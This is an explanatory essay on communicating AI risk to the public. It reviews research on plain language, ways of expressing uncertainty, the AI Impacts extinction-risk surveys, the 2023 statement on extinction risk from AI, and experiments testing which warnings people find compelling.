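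Many voters will already have opinions about AI, and prior opinions seem to matter. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer et al., 2021) reports a study of 43 students selected because they firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two gave human causes for climate change (methane emissions and forest clearing), and two gave natural causes (the sun's activity and the earth's orbit). Each pair had one easy text and one difficult one. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.40 after the easy texts and 3.87 after the difficult ones. The average rating of the author's credibility was 4.33 after the easy texts and 3.49 after the difficult ones, and the average wish to consult an expert was 4.28 and 4.63, respectively.

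Nearly all the difference came from texts that matched what the students already believed. For texts that gave the sun or the earth's orbit as the cause, easy wording had no detectable effect. The sample was small and the students all held the same view, so the result is suggestive at best. If it holds for AI, a plain-language briefing will mostly raise the confidence of people who were already inclined to agree with it.

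Texts about policies may work differently from texts about causes. Scharrer and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael in which people read about policies that matched or opposed their own politics. Simple language made them like the matching policies more and the opposing ones less, possibly because they could see more easily what each policy was. If so, simple language helped them apply their own values, as a good explanation of a law should.

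The easiness effect also occurs in video. Salzmann and colleagues (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students in Germany animated summaries of four psychology papers. Some watched versions based on the scientific abstracts and others plain-language versions. Viewers rated the plain versions more credible (5.16 out of 7, against 4.56) and were somewhat more confident that they could evaluate the research (3.52 against 3.11). They were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information. About half the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video warning them about the effect, but it made no difference.

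The students rated their own confidence, and nobody measured whether they judged the research any worse, so this result doesn't show that plain language makes people overconfident. A person who understands a text better has some reason to feel surer about it. Salzmann and colleagues report other experiments that point the opposite way. In some, references and details of method made a text more credible, and in one direct comparison they affected credibility while easy language did not. In another, readers of plain summaries were more interested in getting the full paper than readers of the scientific abstracts.

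Telling readers that a claim is controversial has partly worked as a remedy. In a 2013 experiment by Scharrer's group, this warning reduced readers' agreement with easy texts and their trust in their own decisions, but it didn't increase their wish to consult an expert. A faithful briefing on AI risk would mention the dispute among experts anyway.

### Ranges and vague hedges

Whether readers trust experts less for admitting uncertainty depends a good deal on how the experts express it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain or of tigers in India. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range (for unemployment, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000),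 and some also read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

The table gives the pooled results, compared with the figure alone, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Statement that the figure is uncertain |
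|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people behind it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

So a source that expresses uncertainty as a range loses almost no trust, while one that uses a vague statement loses more. The result held for immigration, a divisive subject in Britain, and people for and against immigration responded to the uncertainty in the same way. The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

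Words such as "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust because readers did not notice any uncertainty, so a press officer who writes "an estimated 10%" has not really warned anyone. A small loss of trust in a number isn't necessarily harmful, since, as van der Bles and colleagues point out, people who had never considered that a figure might be uncertain have good reason to trust it a little less once they know.

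The figures in those experiments described the present or the recent past, but most of the case for AI safety measures concerns the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing claims about the future in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12 points.

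They then gave 2,309 people in Britain either the past week's average daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week: 591 a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not reduce trust in either case. The vague statement again reduced trust in the number, this time by a quarter of a standard deviation.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to explain a forecast about AI, but the forecast of deaths came from statistical models that could produce a range, while estimates of extinction from AI are personal judgements that hardly overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). A range that wide reflects disagreement between people, and it is unclear whether the public would see it as honest or as a sign that nobody knows anything.

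Kerr and colleagues also distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. They tested only direct uncertainty. The uncertainty in a capability test run on undefended networks is mainly indirect, and readers couldn't learn from a range around "20 out of 50" that nobody was defending the networks.

### What people take "very likely" to mean

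Reports that avoid numbers usually rely on words such as "likely", which people understand very differently. The best-known tests of this concern the terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC defines each term as a range of probabilities, so "very likely" means at least 90% and "very unlikely" means 10% or less.

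Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the official definitions. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same result. Printing the numerical range beside each probability term in the text brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

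These sentences were about climate, but the problem is with ordinary words, so it probably carries over to AI. On the IPCC's scale, a 5% chance of catastrophe is "very unlikely". A reader who takes that phrase to mean 20% will overestimate the danger fourfold, while another will take it to mean that nothing will happen. Writing "very unlikely (about 5%)" should mostly prevent both errors and adds only two words.

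### Exaggeration that starts before the news

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggeration. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) checked where exaggeration first appears by comparing 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and 668 related news stories. The table shows how often the news contained each of three kinds of exaggeration, depending on whether the press release also contained it.

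| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation turned into cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results in animals applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues didn't assign the press releases at random, so some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But the gaps are very large, and the simplest explanation is that journalists repeat claims from the press releases. Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more news coverage, which suggests that universities would lose little by being accurate.

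The exaggeration can also begin in the paper itself. In a press release about the video experiment, the University of Cologne described the easiness effect as viewers finding simplified information "more credible than it objectively is". The experiment didn't measure objective credibility and only compared one group's ratings with another's. But the phrase was already in the paper's introduction. Sumner's method uses the paper as the standard, so it would not count this as an exaggeration.

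Many people now get their summaries from a chatbot. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten language models for conclusions broader than the original. For example, if a paper reported that a treatment helped the patients in one trial, the summary might say that the treatment helps patients. The worst models, which included ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, did this in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries by human experts. Asking for accuracy made such generalisations more common, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

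That last result is alarming but out of date. The ten models appeared between 2023 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so those percentages are not a reliable estimate of a current chatbot's error rate. The type of error is still worth checking for. Most of the papers were medical, but AI test reports contain the same kind of limited result.

### Whether knowledge brings people together

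People who know more about a disputed subject sometimes disagree about it more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, surveyed 1,540 American adults. Those who scored best on science and arithmetic were the most divided about climate change, although the deficit model predicts that they would agree most. As scores rose, concern about the climate increased among people with egalitarian and communal values and decreased among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. The correlations were small (0.08 and −0.12), so knowledge was only weakly related to concern in either group.

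A follow-up experiment suggested a reason. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results to interpret. For some, the table was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75% of users improved, against 84% of non-users, but most people saw the 223 and concluded that the cream worked. People who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret the table correctly.

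Others saw the same figures labelled as crime data from cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. Among people who were good with numbers, those whose political views the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly than those whose views the data contradicted. The gap was only 25 points among people who were bad with numbers. Kahan and colleagues inferred that numerate people use their skill selectively, checking the sums when the first impression is unwelcome.

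That inference is now doubtful. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested it on a large representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. People may well reason in favour of their own side, but it's less clear that skill with numbers makes this worse.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, found that political and religious divides over climate change, stem cells, the Big Bang and human evolution were wider among people with more education and science literacy. They found little sign of this for nanotechnology or genetically modified food, where Americans had not divided along political or religious lines. If AI safety becomes a partisan issue, better education about it may stop helping people agree.

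Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which people with opposing views of AI risk, including experts, held months of structured discussion but converged little. In Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, the researcher Joana Gonçalves de Sá reports from four large surveys that people with a fair amount of scientific knowledge were the most overconfident. Many legislators and journalists who follow AI will be in that group.

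### Experiments on AI itself

Most of these findings come from fields other than AI. The easiness effect comes mainly from medicine and climate, the work on ranges from official statistics and COVID-19, the work on probability words from climate, and the study of press releases from health. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing plain language about AI, since its topics included self-driving cars and surgical robots. Jargon-heavy texts made readers see more risk in the technology and support it less. If the same is true of frontier models, a company could make its product seem safer just by describing it more simply.

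An experiment on chatbots comes closer to testing whether explanation improves judgement than studies of campaign messages about AI risk do. For *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults five conversations in which a chatbot answered a health question. Of these, 116 saw only the standard disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first went through cards describing particular risks, each with an example, and some of them also learned how the technology produces those errors.

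The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than general cards did. But people were no more confident about when to use a chatbot (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 without). Adding the explanation of how errors arise had no significant effect on either measure.

The researchers had hoped confidence would rise. It did not, but that may not be a failure, since people who learn that a tool is less reliable than they thought perhaps ought to feel less sure about when to use it. The experiment did not test whether they made better choices. It does show that describing AI's risks can change people's attitudes without giving them a clearer idea of what to do.

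### The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

One claim about AI risk illustrates most of these problems. In a March 2023 talk called *The AI Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the campaign group Center for Humane Technology said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they cannot control AI. Politicians, journalists and campaigners have since repeated versions of this claim, often as "half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction".

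The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. It repeated the survey on a larger scale in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals took part, or 15% of those contacted.

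Three of the questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in the cause or time period they specified. A fourth asked people to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to estimate how likely the long-run effect is to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

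| What respondents estimated | Year | Number answering | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under half |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41% to 50% |
| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | about half |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
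| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% to 50% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

(For the three questions about extinction in 2023, Grace and colleagues give only the lowest and highest shares, 41.2% and 51.4%. The highest must belong to the question about control, because more than half of the answers can be 10% or above only if the median is too.)

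The claim in the talk therefore rests on 162 people's answers to one question. The median answer was 10%, so about half of them must have answered 10% or more. The claim has some wider support, since 48% of a larger group gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but a quarter of that larger group put the chance at zero. The talk could as easily have used the other question about extinction, which had a median of 5%.

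The question about control got a higher median than the question about extinction from AI in general, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that this might be chance, since different people answered each question, or that a specific story seems more probable than a vague one. The same gap appeared in 2023 with about four times as many answers to the control question, which makes chance less plausible. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates.

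The numbers changed again as people repeated them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean of "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", which leaves out disempowerment, and a minority of very high answers had pulled that mean far above the median of 5%. AI Impacts itself posted that a third to a half of researchers "give over 10%", as DailyAI quotes it, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also has "more than" where the survey counted "at least". The difference matters because many people answer in round numbers, and when the median is exactly 10%, no more than half can have answered above it.

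Sceptics have distorted the survey too. Only 162 of 738 respondents answered the question about control, and some sceptics wrongly assumed that the rest had refused. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each question was shown to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. In 2023, about 95% of respondents answered one of the three questions about extinction. The low response rate is a fairer complaint, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to take part. But the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median answer of 5%.

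Later surveys have not replaced these figures. The group ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the first question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the wording had changed, so the result is weak evidence of what experts think. The organisers of LEAP, a forecasting panel of AI experts, reported one result as the probability of rapid AI progress, when the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say such progress had happened. The organisers corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

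The familiar version of the claim is short and inaccurate:

> Half of AI researchers say there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

An accurate version could look like this, and almost nobody would finish it:

A survey of researchers who had published at six AI venues received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. A randomly assigned group of 661 respondents estimated the probability that loss of control over AI would cause human extinction or comparable disempowerment. Their median estimate was 10% and their mean was 19.4% (SD 26 points), with 51.4% of them giving 10% or higher. Two other wordings of the question, answered by 1,321 and 655 respondents, each produced a median of 5%.

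It is possible to be both accurate and readable:

> In a 2023 survey, AI researchers guessed how likely AI is to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless. The middle answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and between four and five in ten said 10% or more. Only 15% of those invited took part, and nobody knows how accurate such guesses are.

The last version is three times as long as the first but still fits in a news story or a speech. It drops the standard deviations, which would not change anyone's view of a law, but keeps disempowerment, which might. A voter who thinks the only danger is extinction could reasonably favour refuges where some people would survive, but refuges would be of little use against a permanent loss of power to machines.

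Even so, it gives only a forecast and its uncertainty, and people usually quote the claim to support a measure, often a slowdown. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But when respondents were asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

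## Warning of extinction, or of lost jobs and harm to children

The best-known public warning about AI is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability of extinction and names no particular measure to prevent it.

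Some campaigners have since concluded that they should warn the public about lost jobs and harm to children rather than extinction, because they expect people to respond better to those warnings. They still want measures to prevent extinction.

### What the sentence left out

The sentence states only one of the five parts of a justification, the value premise that reducing this risk deserves the kind of effort governments give to pandemics and nuclear war. It implies a factual claim, that AI could cause extinction, without explaining how or how soon. It gives no evidence and no indication of how likely the signatories thought extinction was. It proposes no measure, so it has no link either. Instead, readers got a list of names to defer to. Someone who trusts Hinton has a reason to take the danger seriously, but the sentence won't help her choose between a research fund, a licence for developers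 and a ban.

The Center left these things out on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about specific dangers and remedies, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Hendrycks said that a menu of 30 policies "dilutes the message". He also thought that with a longer text "people might object to small details", according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023).

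This worked, at least for collecting signatures. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but few of them came from the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had criticised that letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He signed the new sentence, which had no technical nuance either but did not call for a pause. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. So the sentence gave the public one useful fact, that many of the people building AI were worried about it.

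Meyer was less generous. He thought the lack of detail attracted company leaders because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. That is a little unfair to Altman, who had already told a Senate committee that he wanted AI regulation and had supported licences for makers of the most advanced models. But the sentence did not commit him or anyone else to those policies.

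The text was also short enough for journalists to print in full. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) did so, and noted that the preamble was more than twice as long. This only partly protected the sentence from bad summaries. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed about the priority the risk should get, but the headline is about its size. These can differ, since a less likely disaster may deserve equal priority if hardly anyone is working to prevent it. Roose made a similar change, writing that the signatories considered AI a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* went further and described them as proclaiming an "extinction crisis", as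 if the disaster had begun.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, asked for more in its Statement on Superintelligence. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes its demand for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement therefore names a measure, and its conditions for lifting the ban imply how the ban would help, by giving scientists time to learn how to control such a system. It also makes public acceptance a separate condition. It still doesn't give evidence or a probability.

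In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, posted a warning that AI could end humanity. He appealed mainly to other AI researchers, asking them to think about whether they wanted to train superintelligent systems without understanding them. Fortune (2026) criticized him for not telling ordinary readers what to do. Some people on social media urged others to call their legislators.

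### Why some Americans disagreed

Most Americans polled on the 2023 sentence agree with it. A survey by Rethink Priorities, a research group, found 59% in favour and 26% against. The group then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. The percentages in the table come from its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety). The last column matches each reason to a part of the justification.

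| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | What they disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | The value premise |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | The factual claim |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | The factual claim, or the need to act now |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% | The factual claim |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Mostly the value premise |
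| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% | The factual claim |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | The factual claim |

Many of the people in the first row objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Rethink Priorities points out that the comparison is ambiguous. It could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it should be on the list. The Center's own headline encouraged the strongest reading, but someone who rejected that reading might still support a law against the danger.

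Other objections concerned things the sentence had left out. People who said AI was not yet dangerous often treated this as settling the matter. Anyone who wants action now needs a further premise, such as that safety research and legislation take years and might come too late if they start only once the danger appears. One respondent didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer. Researchers who fear loss of control have answers to that, and other researchers dispute them, but the 22-word sentence included neither the answers nor the dispute.

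These comments date from 2023, when one man cited Siri's poor dictation as evidence that the danger was far off. Fewer people would say so today. Rethink Priorities cautions that the reasons people give for an opinion may be rationalisations. But the comments suggest that the statement's brevity left the argument about details to the public, who had less information than the signatories.

Even this study was summarized inaccurately in its press release. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* gives 7.9% as the share who thought AI was not yet a threat. In the full report, 7.9% is the share who gave that reason and also said other problems mattered more. The correct figure is 21.6%, so a campaigner who read only the release would underestimate an objection she could address.

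### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 sentence also feared that a public frightened of extinction would stop caring about biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote that the public should be concerned about the real harms that companies do in the name of AI, and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

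Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic danger made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

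This is good evidence against a simple version of the criticism, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time for hearings and could use it on the wrong danger even if every voter cared about both. The experiments measured concern but did not test whether participants understood how a catastrophe might happen or what a law could do about it.

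### Which messages people find compelling

If the two worries don't compete, campaigners can choose between them on other grounds. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should warn of lost jobs and harm to children. They work for two organisations concerned with AI's effects and a campaign agency, and they want more public pressure for rules on AI, including rules against the gravest risks. They argue that talk of extinction fails because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have never experienced anything like an AI takeover.

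An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. Participants therefore saw each message about three times on average, alongside varying sets of other messages.

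Warnings about lost jobs did best, followed by warnings about harm to children. The three messages about children did almost equally well, which suggests that the subject matters more than the wording. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and warnings about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics".

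This method is good at ranking messages but can't show how persuasive each one is. If all 18 had been very persuasive, one would still have come last. The study measured the messages' appeal but didn't test understanding. Participants didn't have to sign or send anything, and they didn't answer questions about whether the messages were true or what they implied for policy.

Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 sentence, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news spread of young people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. But people can support a law without searching for it. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is also evidence against their argument, because it changed opinion even though its subject was as deadly as any AI takeover. Trippenbach and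 colleagues reply that audiences in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is plausible, and it would mean that fear of death alone doesn't make people ignore a warning.

A British trial supports their finding about extinction and casts doubt on the one about jobs. *How to mobilize people on AI risk* sets out a plan by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, to compare messages in randomised experiments. In the group's March 2026 trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so this trial did measure some behaviour, but again it did not measure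 understanding.

The findings on jobs may differ because of the countries or the methods. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues noticed that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. People can therefore find a warning about lost jobs compelling and still not contact a politician.

### Fear, hope and credibility

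Emotional tone also matters. A master's student at Oxford, who posted her results under the name Johanna, divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version emphasized the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

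The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the existential risk extremely high on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, which limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna posted her results still reported that the hopeful article created greater support. She found that people were more likely to favour regulation if they thought it would work. That belief connects the risk to the measure. The 2023 sentence leaves out this connection, as do most tests of campaign messages.

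The study measured opinions, emotions and intentions, not what readers understood. She advises caution because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results.

A longer explanation can change opinions too. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. He then faced 35 minutes of questions and counterarguments from a physicist. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, agreement with the 2023 sentence rose from 93% to 96% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. (In other polls, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with it.)

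The biggest changes were among people who had heard little about the subject. Their estimates of the risk rose by 12 percentage points on average, and their confidence in those estimates by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. None of them lowered their estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it. Newcomers had more to learn, so they had more reason to change their minds, but they were also less able to notice a weak argument. A survey of opinions can't separate these explanations, but a few questions about what Soares and his critics had argued might have.

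### Making a distant risk feel close

A campaigner who thinks extinction is too remote for people to care about can try to make it easier to imagine instead of changing the subject. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. It asks about their circumstances, invents a beginning that fits, and offers short continuations as they write.

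Neither of their experiments was about AI risk. In one, with 1,007 Americans, some participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894, some imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the personal stories compared with an expert-written story on the same subject and with using the system to write about something unrelated.

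| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for policies against it | Expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| | Unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but they changed policy opinions much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less polarising. The effects in the study of science funding were also larger among people who knew little about the subject.

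The experiments measured closeness and policy attitudes but didn't test understanding, so AI campaigners should draw only limited lessons from them. A vivid story about a satellite attack isn't evidence of how likely one is, but analysts at least know a good deal about what satellites do and what would stop working without them. Someone writing a personal story about an AI takeover would have to invent most of its steps, and readers might later remember those steps as evidence.

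### Language that makes AI sound unstoppable

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how people think about public issues, objects to apocalyptic warnings for a different reason, which one of its researchers explained in The Contrarian in late 2026. The institute has studied Americans' thinking about AI since 2022 and has found two common outlooks, that AI leads to utopia and that it leads to apocalypse. People with either outlook see the outcome as inevitable, and those who think nothing can stop AI have little reason to demand a law.

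Even supporters of regulation talk this way. Senator Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier beside the "rushing stream" of AI risks. He presumably wanted his colleagues to hurry, but a listener could conclude that they didn't need to. The institute also objects to describing AI systems as people with motives. It says when policymakers talk of "rogue" agents, they look for ways to catch and punish the agents, and overlook the companies that built them.

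The Contrarian's article recommends explaining that people make these products, that the makers and their data have biases, and that lawmakers can control this industry like any other. It gives no figures for how well this works. But Johanna found that people who doubted that regulation would work were less willing to support it, which is consistent with this advice.

One weakness of the advice is that the article also describes AI products as things "over which humans have control". That is right about companies and the law, since governments can license a developer, fine it or close its data centre. But as a description of how an advanced model will behave, it has the same fault as "AI is just a tool". A careful speaker can say that legislators have power over AI companies, but that the companies may not have reliable control over their models. Both claims support regulation without making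 disaster sound inevitable.

Warnings about superintelligence may also excite investors. A system that could overpower humanity could presumably also do a great deal of profitable work, so believing the warning could make an investor want the shares more. The Los Angeles Times headlined a 2023 article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* and asked in the same headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. More money is at stake now, with Anthropic's public offering in late 2026 reported at $2 trillion. But Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and most academics who signed had no model to sell. The danger could also be real even if companies do use such warnings as advertising.

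### Campaigning on jobs because of extinction

The message tests give a campaigner who fears extinction a practical reason to talk about lost jobs and harm to children instead. Her advertisements might mention only those, even though she wants to stop companies from training more powerful models. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. They expect pressure over everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce the larger risks.

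There are good reasons to warn of lost jobs and harm to children. People may well lose their jobs to AI, and some parents have good reason to worry about what chatbots tell their children. Someone who gives accurate facts about both says nothing false. People often support the same law for different reasons, and those who accept the convergence view of public reason see nothing wrong with that. Such an alliance already seems to be forming in Britain, where IPPR, a think tank, describes a growing coalition of people worried about extreme risks, copyright and children's safety. The signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk didn't share all their reasons either.

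A narrow concern can also lead to a broad law. In Britain, the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of self-harm material online, helped build support for the Online Safety Act. The Act covers much more than children and self-harm, but most of it still concerns what people see online, so it is only weak evidence that a law about children and chatbots would grow to cover loss of control.

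Whether the jobs campaign distorts depends mainly on whether the measure would do anything for jobs. One objection to such a campaign is that it may fail Rawls's test of sincerity, but that wouldn't show that it distorts, because voters might get a sound argument from an insincere advertisement or be misled by a sincere one.

| Measure | Effect on jobs | Effect on children | Effect on loss of control |
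|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and income support | Helps people who lose work | Little | None |
| Age limits on companion chatbots | None | Reduces contact with them | None |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Very little | Little, unless they also cover harm to children | Helps if the tests reveal the danger and developers act on it |
| A pause in training stronger models | Slows further losses, though existing models still replace workers | Little, since today's chatbots stay available | Gives researchers time to find safeguards |

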